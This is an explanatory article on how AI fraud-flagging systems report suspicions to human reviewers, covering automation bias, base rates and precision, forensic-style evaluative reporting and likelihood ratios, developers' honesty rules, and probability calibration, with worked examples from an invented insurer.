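# How AI systems should report suspected fraud and violations to human reviewers

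## Flags, reviewers and automation bias

Insurers, banks, benefit agencies and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out cases that may involve fraud or a breach of their rules. The software usually only raises a *flag*, a signal that a case deserves a person's attention. A *reviewer*, such as a fraud analyst, claims handler or content moderator, then decides what to do. The *report* is everything the reviewer sees with the flag, including any score, wording, reasons and evidence.

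The design of the report can change the reviewer's decision. Research that began in aviation found that people sometimes follow a machine's output and discount the evidence against it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. A reviewer with this bias may turn down an honest claimant they would have cleared if they had read the file carefully.

### The path of a suspicious case

Before anything happens to the person concerned, a model flags the case and reports it to a human reviewer. Most cases never get that far. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) reports that Fremtind, one of Norway's largest insurers, resolves 99.9% of its claims without an investigation. When its investigators do open a case, they can dismiss the suspicion, refer the customer to the police, or close the case still suspicious but without enough evidence for a referral. The last outcome is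 common, so reviewers often have to act on a suspicion that nobody will ever confirm or refute. The claims that Fremtind released for research, which run from 2020 to 2025, include 1,582 that investigators concluded were fraud and 1,800 that they closed for lack of evidence.

Insurers traditionally used rules written by experts to choose which claims to examine. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes a common replacement, in which a model estimates each claim's probability of fraud and the insurer investigates only the highest-ranked claims. An insurer that treats uninvestigated claims as legitimate, as Fremtind does, then records any fraud the model misses as an honest claim.

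Investigating a flag takes staff time, and the customer may resent it, even if the reviewer clears the flag. If the reviewer upholds the suspicion, an insurer may refuse to pay and call the police, or a benefit agency may stop someone's payments. In content moderation, a model might score a post for hate speech, and the moderator then deletes the post, suspends the account or leaves both alone. Public agencies have wrongly accused large numbers of people based on automated flags.

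### Scores and written narratives

Older systems are classifiers, which learn from past cases and give each new case a score. This ranks the case against others but doesn't show the reviewer where to look. A language model can instead write an explanation of why the case looks suspicious. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) says such models can summarise evidence, build timelines, trace links between people and companies, and draft case narratives for fraud and money-laundering teams.

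*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore bank OCBC combines a classifier with a language model to find money mules, people whose accounts pass on the proceeds of fraud. Each week the classifier scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases on 280 features, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out. A second program calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The language model then turns the ten most influential features into a short narrative of warning signs and reasons, and analysts investigate about 100 cases.

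The language model in this design only explains the classifier's alerts. It receives the score and ten features, so its narrative contains no evidence that the classifier lacked, though an analyst could easily take it for a second opinion. OCBC's analysts liked the narratives and said they could judge more quickly whether an alert was plausible. But the three language models the bank tried exaggerated the influence of features, occasionally by a factor of ten. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a narrative meant only as an explanation may still influence the analyst.

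Other designs have a language model do the investigating. *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to carry out key steps of a credit card investigation and write up the result for analysts who have more alerts than they can handle. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) similarly proposes using a language model to read case files from SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and flag specific possible errors. An experienced reviewer can check a specific error directly, but a reviewer given only a risk score has to search for a problem that may not exist. However, the SNAP proposal is based on a simulation that assumes reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they examine.

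### Why most flags can be wrong

Take an invented insurer that handles 10,000 claims a month. Fraudsters file 2% of them. This share of all cases that really are fraudulent is the *base rate*. The insurer's model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, which gives the following month:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
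| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 are right. The *precision* of the model, the share of flagged cases that really are fraudulent, is therefore 27%. The same figure comes from the rates alone:

precision = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

This model is good by ordinary standards, sorting 9,490 of the 10,000 claims correctly, yet it is wrong about almost three of every four people it flags. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate on honest claims produces more false flags than a high detection rate produces correct ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the model as 95% accurate, but that figure is a poor selling point because a model that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate.

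In this example, the base rate largely determines what share of flags are correct. If only 0.2% of claims were fraudulent, the same model would be right in 18 flags out of 517, or about 3%. If 20% were fraudulent, it would be right in 1,800 out of 2,200, or 82%. A reviewer who hears that the model "catches 90% of fraud" and concludes that 90% of flags are fraud has confused the share of fraud the model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. At this insurer, that mistake would make a flagged claim seem more than three times as likely to be fraudulent as it is.

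Some real systems do much better than 27%. OCBC's analysts confirmed 89% of the cases that the model sent them, largely because the bank passes on only a small fraction of what it scores. But the analysts received the narratives with the cases, so the 89% includes any cases they confirmed only because they deferred to the model.

If a handler at the invented insurer upheld every flag, 490 honest claimants would be wronged each month. Clearing every flag would be right more often, in 73% of cases, but the insurer would then pay out on all 180 frauds that the model had caught. Paying people to review the flags makes sense only if they can tell the honest claims from the fraudulent ones.

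### The errors reviewers make

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Suppose the insurer's model flags a claim for water damage as suspicious, but the file holds a plumber's invoice that supports the claimant's dates. The handler shows automation bias if they give the invoice little weight because of the flag.

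*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that Mosier and colleagues, who named the bias, split the resulting mistakes into two types. A *commission error* means acting on a wrong flag or recommendation, as when the handler refuses the honest water-damage claim. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a handler approves an unflagged theft claim although the receipt for the stolen watch is dated after the theft. Omission errors can also happen inside a flagged case. If the report points to a doubtful invoice, the handler may check the invoice, find it in order and miss the altered photograph on the next page.

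*Over-reliance* is following the system when it is wrong, for example when a handler accepts the label "staged collision" for a genuine accident. *Under-reliance* is rejecting the system's output when it is right. For example, a handler who has cleared thirty false flags since Monday may clear a correct one out of habit and pay an inflated repair bill.

Over-reliance and automation bias overlap but are not the same. If a handler studies a wrong flag carefully, finds nothing against it and upholds it, the result is over-reliance, but the handler has not disregarded any evidence. Researchers who want to isolate the bias therefore use a stricter measure, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from a review by Goddard and colleagues. They count the cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the system's wrong answer. To do this, they need a record of the person's judgment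 before seeing the output.

Asking reviewers how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, participants gave lower trust ratings to the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### How common the bias is, and in whom

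Automation bias is well established, but its size is poorly known and appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions. Bengio and colleagues find it "in some contexts". In older studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, users both overlooked problems that the automation had missed and acted on its wrong advice. Newer studies find automation bias with AI, including in medical diagnosis.

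An experiment cited in the Safety Report found a weaker effect than its summary suggests. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they made fewer corrections. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their accuracy was no lower, at 68% against 66% for the others. Attitudes to AI and the kind of error made a clearer difference. People who viewed AI favourably let more errors through, and workers caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of the mistakes that took an understanding of the rules to spot. A mistaken suspicion of fraud is probably more like the second kind of error.

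There is some reason to expect less automation bias from claims handlers doing their real jobs than from online study participants. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from crowd workers with no stake in the task. Studies in which domain experts did work that matched their real jobs found much weaker effects or none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the literature may come from participants who had no incentive to check. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the results were known, and the handful of studies behind it also differed in task and difficulty.

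Two studies of professionals suggest the opposite. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions attributed to an AI system that did not exist. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82% to 45.5%, but they were still wrong more than half the time. The design favoured the bias, because the first ten suggestions were deliberately all correct, to build confidence in the system.

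*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these studies to fraud and benefit work. The researchers gave 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about SNAP rules, and most of the caseworkers also saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers controlled. A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, from 38% without help. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers answered correctly, accuracy fell by about two-thirds, though the comparison included only four such questions. The caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work, and 37% of them failed an attention check. The researchers kept the inattentive caseworkers in the main analysis, arguing that real caseworkers are distracted too, which seems right for predicting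 behaviour in an office.

The same caseworkers also ignored good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, though they would have scored 100% by copying its answers. Such under-reliance is a familiar problem, especially among experts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites professional forecasters and experienced radiologists who became less accurate by dismissing sound advice, while novices more often followed bad advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found ten that described over-reliance or related biases, and others that described clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing the system err. A report designed only to make reviewers more sceptical would make under-reliance worse.

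Evidence from real decisions is scarcer and more encouraging. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation covering 14 months and 4,752 child-protection referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual case records directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later referrals for maltreatment fell. Professionals can evidently use a score well, but the average gain could still hide over-reliance in cases where the score was wrong.

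People may be no more deferential to machines than to one another. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Lancaster University experiment in which 295 online participants judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance, which was wrong half the time. The researchers told one group that the guidance came from AI and the other that it came from people. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the guidance or in how accurate they were. But in the AI guidance group, participants with more positive attitudes to AI tended to be worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, an association not found in the human guidance group.

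Participants in the AI group agreed with correct guidance on 30.5 of 40 faces and with wrong guidance on 17.9 of 40. Pearson and colleagues attribute this gap to strategic use of the guidance, but their own baseline suggests that it reflects how accurately people judge faces unaided. In earlier research, people without guidance got about 67% of faces right. Someone with that accuracy who ignored the guidance would still agree with about 27 of the 40 correct hints and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. By this estimate, the guidance changed participants' answers on roughly four or five faces in each set of 40, whether it was right or wrong, and overall accuracy was about the same as it would have been without guidance.

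*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar weakness with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were only slightly able to tell the two apart. If handlers at the invented insurer treated their 670 flags the same way, they would uphold about 300 of the 490 false suspicions and dismiss 50 of the 180 true ones. Handlers who knew that most flags were wrong would probably override more of them, which would spare some honest claimants but let more fraud through.

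## Deciding what the report claims

A fraud report can describe what the system found, suggest an explanation, estimate the chance of fraud or accuse somebody. These take very different amounts of evidence, so the designer has to decide which the system can support. Forensic scientists face a similar problem, because they also report findings to people who make the decision. They compare how well the evidence fits competing explanations and leave the verdict to the court.

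### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a customer of the invented insurer claims for water damage on 3 March, then sends in a plumber's invoice dated 27 February. The invoice is a PDF, and the file's stored creation date is 6 March. A report on this claim could contain any of four statements:

| | Example | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The invoice file has a creation date of 6 March, three days after the customer filed the claim. | The file |
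| Inference | Someone may have made the invoice for the claim. | Knowledge of how such files come about |
| Probability | There is a 27% chance that this claim is fraudulent. | Records of how similar flagged claims turned out |
| Accusation | The customer forged the invoice to get money from the insurer. | Proof of who made the invoice and what they intended |

The file alone can support the system's observation if the wording stays close to what the system found. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, treats "I found none of the material" as a fact, but warns that "None of the material was present" may not be one. Similarly, the report should give the file's creation date without stating that someone wrote the invoice on 6 March. A plumber who exports an old invoice again, or a customer who scans a paper copy, creates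 a new file with a new date.

The inference is safe only because it is so weak. Almost any finding "may" have a guilty explanation. The Regulator points out that knowing an explanation is possible does not show how probable the findings would be if it were true. "Consistent with fraud" has the same weakness, since the late file date is also consistent with an honest claim.

A probability is more informative, but the system can't get one from the invoice alone. The 27% comes from the insurer's base rate and the model's error rates, and it describes flagged claims as a group. The system can justify that figure if someone has checked it against the outcomes of past claims. A language model that reads the invoice and writes "85% likely to be fraud" is giving a figure that nobody has checked in this way.

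The accusation is the hardest to support because fraud requires intent. The same file could result if the customer forged the invoice, if the plumber re-sent a lost original, or if the plumber wrote up a February job late and put the date of the work on it. More data might show which program made the file or whose computer it came from, but someone would still have to judge what the customer knew and meant, usually after talking to them. Training on past cases doesn't solve the problem either. The records at Fremtind, the Norwegian insurer, hold investigators' conclusions, so a model trained on them learns to predict those conclusions, including any mistakes.

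The Regulator separates questions about where a trace came from, what somebody did and whether they committed an offence. Experts may give opinions on the first two, but science cannot determine whether someone was dishonest or reckless. Experts should also choose neutral words, because "shoved" can convey something that "pushed" does not. An insurer's report can likewise go no further than what somebody may have done, and use "created" instead of "forged".

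Some violations don't depend on intent. The Regulator's example is driving under the influence of alcohol, where a measurement above the legal limit may effectively establish the violation, though the court still decides. Likewise, a benefit agency has overpaid someone whose income was above the limit, whether or not the person meant to hide it. If payroll and benefit records belong to the same person and cover the same period, a system that compares them can support a firm statement about the overpayment, but not a statement that the person lied.

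### Evaluative reporting

Forensic scientists call their method *evaluative reporting*. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes set it out in a guideline for its member laboratories (ENFSI, 2015). The examiner starts with at least two explanations that can't both be true, usually the prosecution's and the defence's. Before examining anything, the examiner lists the possible findings and estimates how probable each would be under each explanation. After the examination, the examiner reports how much more probable the actual findings are under one explanation than under the other.

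The examiner doesn't report how probable the explanations themselves are, because that depends on all the other evidence, most of which only the court hears. The insurer's claims handler is in the same position as the court, because they can ring the customer, read the policy history and look at the photographs.

One of ENFSI's examples shows why the examiner should set out the explanations first. Police allege that a suspect kicked in a double-glazed window, and the suspect denies having been near it. The examiner expects a kick to leave a lot of glass from both panes on the kicker's clothes, but finds only two fragments, both matching the same pane. ENFSI says it would be misleading to ask only whether those fragments came from the window, because the dispute is about whether the suspect kicked it, and the small amount of glass is relevant to that.

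A system that searches a claim for anything odd and then builds an explanation around it makes the same mistake. If the customer had invented the plumber, there would probably be other signs, such as a business address that doesn't exist. If the system looked for such signs and found none, the report should include that.

ENFSI holds that nobody can assess the strength of the findings without a competing explanation. This rule is awkward for fraud detection, because the system usually flags a case before anyone has asked the customer to explain. The Regulator covers a similar case, in which a suspect refuses to comment. There, the expert supplies a stand-in explanation, makes clear that it didn't come from the suspect, and offers to redo the assessment if the suspect gives another. A specific stand-in is better than a bare denial such as "the customer did not forge the invoice", which can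 make the evidence look as strong as possible.

The method is practical enough for routine casework. The whole Netherlands Forensic Institute has used it since 2010, according to its *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015). But Biedermann, in *Guidance documents for evaluative reporting in forensic science*, describes resistance caused by limited resources and traditional habits of thought, and an insurer's fraud team may well have even less time per case than a laboratory.

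Biedermann also stresses that the ENFSI guideline applies only to reports for use in court. A flag is closer to a lead in a police investigation. For leads, the Regulator lets experts list possible explanations without measuring the support for each, as long as they make clear that the list doesn't show how strong the evidence is. This looser form suits most flags, and the insurer can add a measured figure where it has the data. But facts alone would not be enough. The Regulator advises against purely factual reports if the reader has to draw an inference to use them. A handler who learns only the file's creation date can't tell whether honest customers' invoices often look the same.

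### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* puts the comparison between two explanations into a number:

likelihood ratio = (probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true) / (probability of the evidence if the innocent explanation is true)

A likelihood ratio above 1 supports the suspicion, a ratio below 1 supports the innocent explanation, and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither. The insurer's model flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.

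To get from this ratio to a probability of fraud, the insurer also needs the odds of fraud before the flag. *Bayes' rule*, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Of every 100 claims, 2 are fraudulent and 98 are honest, so the odds of fraud before the flag are 2 to 98. Multiplying these odds by 18 gives 36 to 98, so the probability of fraud after the flag is 36 / (36 + 98), or 27%. This matches the 180 frauds among the insurer's 670 monthly flags.

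A handler who hears that the ratio is 18 may conclude that the odds of guilt are 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Lawyers and forensic scientists call this mistake the *prosecutor's fallacy*, or *transposing the conditional*. The handler has ignored the odds before the flag, and so has assumed that fraudulent claims are as common as honest ones. On that assumption, the handler would expect about 635 frauds among the month's 670 flags. The Regulator suggests that experts prevent the mistake by explaining in the report that the ratio compares how probable the observations are under each explanation, and does not show which explanation is more likely.

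Words can mislead in the same way. On ENFSI's illustrative scale, a ratio between 10 and 100 counts as "moderate support". The insurer could therefore correctly describe every flag as moderate support for fraud, even though nearly three-quarters of the flagged customers are honest. Experiments can test how reviewers understand such phrases.

Further evidence updates the odds again, by an amount that depends on how common that evidence is in honest cases as well as fraudulent ones. Suppose that, among flagged claims with an invoice, the file date is later than the claim in 40% of the fraudulent cases and 10% of the honest ones. The late date then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds of fraud from 36:98 to 144:98, a probability of 60%. If honest customers often ask for a second copy, so that 30% of their invoices have a late date too, the ratio is only 1.3 and the probability rises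 to 33%.

Those invented percentages have to describe flagged claims, not all claims. If the model raised the flag partly because of the file date, late dates will also be common among the honest claims it flags, so using figures from all claims would count the same evidence twice. The Regulator warns about this double-counting when experts combine findings. It also advises withholding information that experts don't need, such as a suspect's previous convictions. An insurer could likewise have a language model assess the invoice without giving it the classifier's score.

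Odds between two explanations can be turned into a probability only if the explanations cover every case, as "fraudulent" and "honest" do. "The customer made up the invoice" and "the plumber sent a second copy" leave out other possibilities, such as that a relative who arranged the repair forged the invoice without telling the customer. In that case, the evidence could strongly favour one of the two explanations even though both are false.

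Forensic scientists disagree about where the probabilities should come from. ENFSI accepts an expert's own estimate if the expert can justify it and keeps a record of its basis. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* rejects personal probabilities and argues that practitioners should calculate the ratio from data and report how precise it is. The Regulator takes a middle position, in which experts with good data report a number, those with limited data give its order of magnitude, and those with only their experience describe the strength of the evidence in words and say that their judgment rests on experience. This rule seems sensible for the insurer, which has measured its model's performance but probably has no statistics on the dates of plumbers' files.

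Even the measured ratio is uncertain. The invented insurer knows that its model catches 90% of fraud, but a real insurer that records missed fraud as honest can't be sure how much its model catches. If the model actually caught 60% and everything else stayed the same, the ratio would be 12 and the probability of fraud after a flag would be about 20%. ENFSI advises experts to test different assumptions in this way.

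### Developers' rules on honesty

An insurer that uses a general-purpose language model to write its reports should also know how the developer wants the model to express uncertainty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. A report that mentioned the late file date but left out a matching bank payment would break this rule, even if every sentence were accurate.

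Askell and colleagues also want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. A fraud report should therefore include enough of the evidence for the handler to be able to disagree with the flag.

A report should still be specific. The constitution calls deliberately vague or noncommittal answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, "epistemic cowardice" and treats them as a breach of honesty. An insurer worried about complaints might prefer a report such as "This claim has some unusual features and may merit further review." Nobody could prove that sentence wrong, but the handler learns nothing from it beyond the fact that the claim was flagged. If the system found a mismatch between two dates, the report should give both dates.

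OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has similar rules. It treats withholding information as a form of lying if the information would materially change the user's understanding. Under the spec, models should express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. OpenAI ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. A report that confidently called every flagged claim fraudulent would give the worst kind of answer in 73% of cases.

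One of OpenAI's examples is about motive, which is closely related to intent. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. A good answer gives the reported and possible reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them. An answer breaks the rules if it states a motive as fact, or if it says only that the question is hard and everything is speculation. A report on the plumber's invoice could make either mistake.

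OpenAI wants models to express uncertainty in ordinary language by default and to give percentages only if the user or developer asks. The Regulator prefers numbers when the data are good enough. An insurer can satisfy both by supplying a figure it has measured, such as the 27%, instead of asking the language model to come up with one.

OpenAI updated the document on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises and to add a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). The clarification about premises matters here because a handler may well ask "Why did the customer forge this?" before anyone has established that the customer did.

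Under either company's rules, an insurer that wants innocent explanations in its reports should ask for them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can override the defaults on truthfulness, but only explicitly, so an insurer that told a model to list only the grounds for suspicion might get only those. Anthropic doesn't let businesses use Claude to give users false information that could deceive them, but it does let them restrict Claude to particular tasks.

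The documents also don't cover every model. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models and accepts that some specialised ones don't fully fit it, and neither document applies to an insurer's own fraud classifier. Both companies describe the behaviour they aim for and acknowledge that their models sometimes fall short, so the insurer still has to test the model it uses.

### Rewriting a flag

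An accusatory flag on the water-damage claim might read: "Fraud alert. Customer submitted fabricated invoice. High risk. Recommend refusal." The same evidence supports this report instead:

> The plumber's invoice is dated 27 February, the customer filed the claim on 3 March, and the PDF of the invoice has a creation date of 6 March. It is possible that (a) someone wrote the invoice after 3 March to support the claim, or that (b) the plumber did the work in February and made a new copy of the invoice when the customer asked for one. Nobody has asked the customer yet, so (b) is the system's own suggestion. Either would account for the creation date, and the insurer has no figures on how often honest customers' invoices have a creation date this late. The system has not checked whether the plumber's business exists, whether the plumber issued this invoice, or whether the customer paid it. The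 plumber's record of the job and the customer's proof of payment would settle the matter. A payment to the plumber in late February would strongly support (b), and if the plumber has no record of the job, that would strongly support (a).

Nothing in the file supports the word "fabricated" or the recommendation to refuse, so the new version leaves both out. It refers to "someone" because the system can't identify who wrote the invoice. It also leaves out the 27%, which a handler might mistake for an assessment of the invoice.

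The last part states, before anyone phones to ask, what each answer would mean. ENFSI considers an expert's claim that the results fit their expectations more trustworthy if the expert wrote those expectations down beforehand. Writing down what each answer would mean also makes it harder for a suspicious handler to treat every answer as confirmation.

The two checks would probably show whether the invoice is genuine, but they would not prove intent. A plumber involved in a fraud could vouch for a false invoice, so the report also includes a request for proof of payment. If the plumber had never heard of the job, the handler would still have to find out whether the customer knew the invoice was false.

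### Reviewers who want a verdict

A handler with hundreds of flags to clear may well prefer the original alert, which takes seconds to read. At 15 minutes each, the insurer's 670 monthly flags would take about 168 hours, roughly one full-time job. The objection is fair because a careful report doesn't help a handler who has no time to read it.

A verdict saves time only if the handler accepts it. A handler who wants to check the verdict still needs the evidence and will have to find it in the file. If every alert is labeled "fraud", the label adds no information to the flag, and most of the customers accused are honest. If the system could identify the false flags, the insurer would do better not to send them to handlers.

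A busy handler mainly needs to know what to do next, so the report can open with a recommendation, such as "Ask the plumber for the job record before paying", and put the explanations underneath. A 27% chance of fraud is more than enough to justify a phone call but far too low to justify a refusal. The Regulator considers evaluative reporting compatible with short reports. Its guidance covers streamlined forensic reports, in which the expert can number the opinions so that the defence can accept or challenge each one.

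The recommended check should also be quick, because the experiment by Beck and colleagues suggests that a handler who has to track down three documents may just uphold the flag. Forensic practice can't show whether claims handlers would make better decisions with this layout, so finding out would take a trial with handlers.

The report can sometimes state a finding without qualification. The Regulator allows categorical opinions about where something came from when no plausible alternative remains. If two customers each send in a photograph of a damaged ceiling and the files match exactly, the report can state that they are identical. The handler would still have to find out whose ceiling it was and how the other customer got the picture.

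## Calibrating the probability and choosing which cases to flag

The insurer's 27% is an average over 670 flagged claims, some far more suspicious than others. Ideally, a report on one claim would give the probability for that claim. Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) warns that investigators may read such a score as the true likelihood of fraud, although common types of model often produce scores that are systematically too high or too low.

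A score works as a probability only if it is *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the claims the model scores at 30% prove fraudulent. The insurer can check this against past claims. It also needs calibrated scores to decide which claims to flag, because it has to weigh the chance of catching a fraud against the cost of a review.

### Measuring calibration

The basic check is to group past claims by stated probability and compare each group's figure with the share that turned out to be fraudulent. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the insurer's model gives every claim one of four probabilities, and the insurer flags everything at 30% or above:

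| Stated probability | Claims | Frauds | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9,330 | 20 | 0.2% | almost none |
| 30% | 400 | 40 | 10% | 20 points |
| 60% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 20 points |
| 90% | 70 | 60 | 86% | 4 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots these groups, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed share up the side. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here the 30% and 60% groups fall well below it, so the model overestimates the risk.

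*Expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |observed share − stated probability|

For the insurer, this gives (9,330 × 0.0001 + 400 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.20 + 70 × 0.04) / 10,000, or about 0.012.

The *Brier score* needs no groups. It takes the stated probability p for each claim, subtracts the outcome y (1 for fraud, 0 for honest), squares the difference and averages over all N claims:

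Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

If the model gives a claim a 60% probability of fraud, the claim adds 0.16 to the sum if it is fraudulent and 0.36 if it is honest. The insurer's model scores 0.0137, and lower is better.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out two weaknesses of ECE. It changes with how the predictions are grouped, and a model can bring it close to zero by giving every case the average rate as its probability. A model that gave every claim a 2% probability would have a perfect ECE at this insurer but be useless for choosing which claims to examine. Its Brier score would be 0.0196, worse than 0.0137, because the Brier score is best only when the probabilities match the true frequencies.

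A vendor may instead quote the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest claim. It measures only ranking, so halving well-calibrated scores would leave the AUROC unchanged even though the probabilities would be too low.

Some gaps are due to chance. Even if the 90% figure were exactly right, the observed share in a group of 70 claims would typically differ from it by 3 or 4 points, so the gap in the last row is not evidence that the figure is wrong. A 20-point gap over 400 claims is far too large to be due to chance.

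### Errors that a good average hides

An ECE of 0.012 means the stated probabilities are off by only 1.2 points on average across all claims. The average is this low because 93% of the claims are in the bottom group, where the model is almost exactly right and no handler looks. Among the 670 flagged claims, the average gap is 18 points. The stated probabilities there imply 303 frauds, but there are only 180. An insurer should therefore measure calibration separately for the flagged claims, since handlers see only those probabilities.

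A related problem arose in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), which tested models that look for mistakes in radiology reports. The models' probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, so ECE mostly measured whether those extreme probabilities were trustworthy and would reveal little about a rare case at 50%.

Calibration can also fail for particular groups of people. Suppose the insurer corrects the 60% figure to the observed 40%. Of those 200 claims, 100 came from new customers, and 60 of these were fraudulent. The other 100 came from long-standing customers, and 20 of these were fraudulent. The corrected figure is right for the 200 claims together, but it is 20 percentage points too low for new customers and 20 points too high for long-standing ones.

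The usual fix, *isotonic regression*, doesn't solve this. It replaces each score with the frequency observed at about that level, while ensuring that a higher score never gets a lower probability. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) compared it with several methods designed to calibrate groups as well as the whole. Across 11 datasets, isotonic regression gave the best overall calibration but reduced the error in the worst-calibrated group by only 9.6% on average, and on three datasets it made that error worse. The paper's own method, which learns corrections from people's characteristics as well as their scores, reduced that error by 56.1%.

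Meta, where most of the team works, uses the method in hundreds of live models. An insurer with 200 fraud cases a month has much less data. In a group of 100 claims with 20 fraud cases, the observed share could be 8 points off by chance, so the insurer should check a few large groups that matter rather than many small ones.

All of these checks require knowing which claims were fraudulent. Where many suspicions stay unresolved, as at Fremtind, a model would look overconfident if the insurer counted the unresolved claims as honest and underconfident if it counted them as fraud, so it would be sensible to calculate both versions. A real insurer that investigates only flagged claims would not know about the 20 missed frauds in the bottom row.

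### Correcting for a changed base rate

Fraud is so rare that developers often train a model on a more balanced set of cases. They might *undersample* the honest claims, keeping every fraud and discarding honest claims until there are equal numbers of each. The scores then fit a population in which half the claims are fraudulent, and a handler who reads them as probabilities will badly overestimate the risk.

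Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a formula for the correction. If p is the score, b the share of frauds in training and b′ the real base rate, the corrected probability is:

p′ = b′ × (p − pb) / (b − pb + b′p − bb′)

Suppose a model trained on half fraudulent cases gives a claim a score of 0.80, at an insurer where 2% of claims are fraudulent. The adjusted probability of fraud is 0.008 / 0.106, or about 7.5%.

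The same answer is easier to calculate with odds. A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds in the training data were 1 to 1, so the evidence in the claim has a likelihood ratio of 4. The insurer's prior odds are 2 to 98. Multiplying by 4 gives 8 to 98, which is a probability of 8 / 106, or 7.5%.

| Score after balanced training | Probability if 2% of claims are fraudulent | If 4% are |
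|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 4% |
| 0.80 | 7.5% | 14% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.98 | 50% | 67% |

A claim needs a score of 0.98 before it is as likely to be fraudulent as honest.

The correction works only if the base rate is all that has changed, and fraudulent and honest claims each still look the way they did in training. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the example of a bank that moves its fraud model to a new type of credit card. The bank has too few fraud cases on the new card to train a model but enough data to estimate how common fraud is, so the correction is very useful. But if criminals exploit the new card in a new way, adjusting for the fraud rate won't help.

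The formula also does not correct the model's own errors. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) discusses a version based on the share of honest cases the developer kept, and notes that it gives perfect probabilities only if the model's scores were already perfect for the balanced data.

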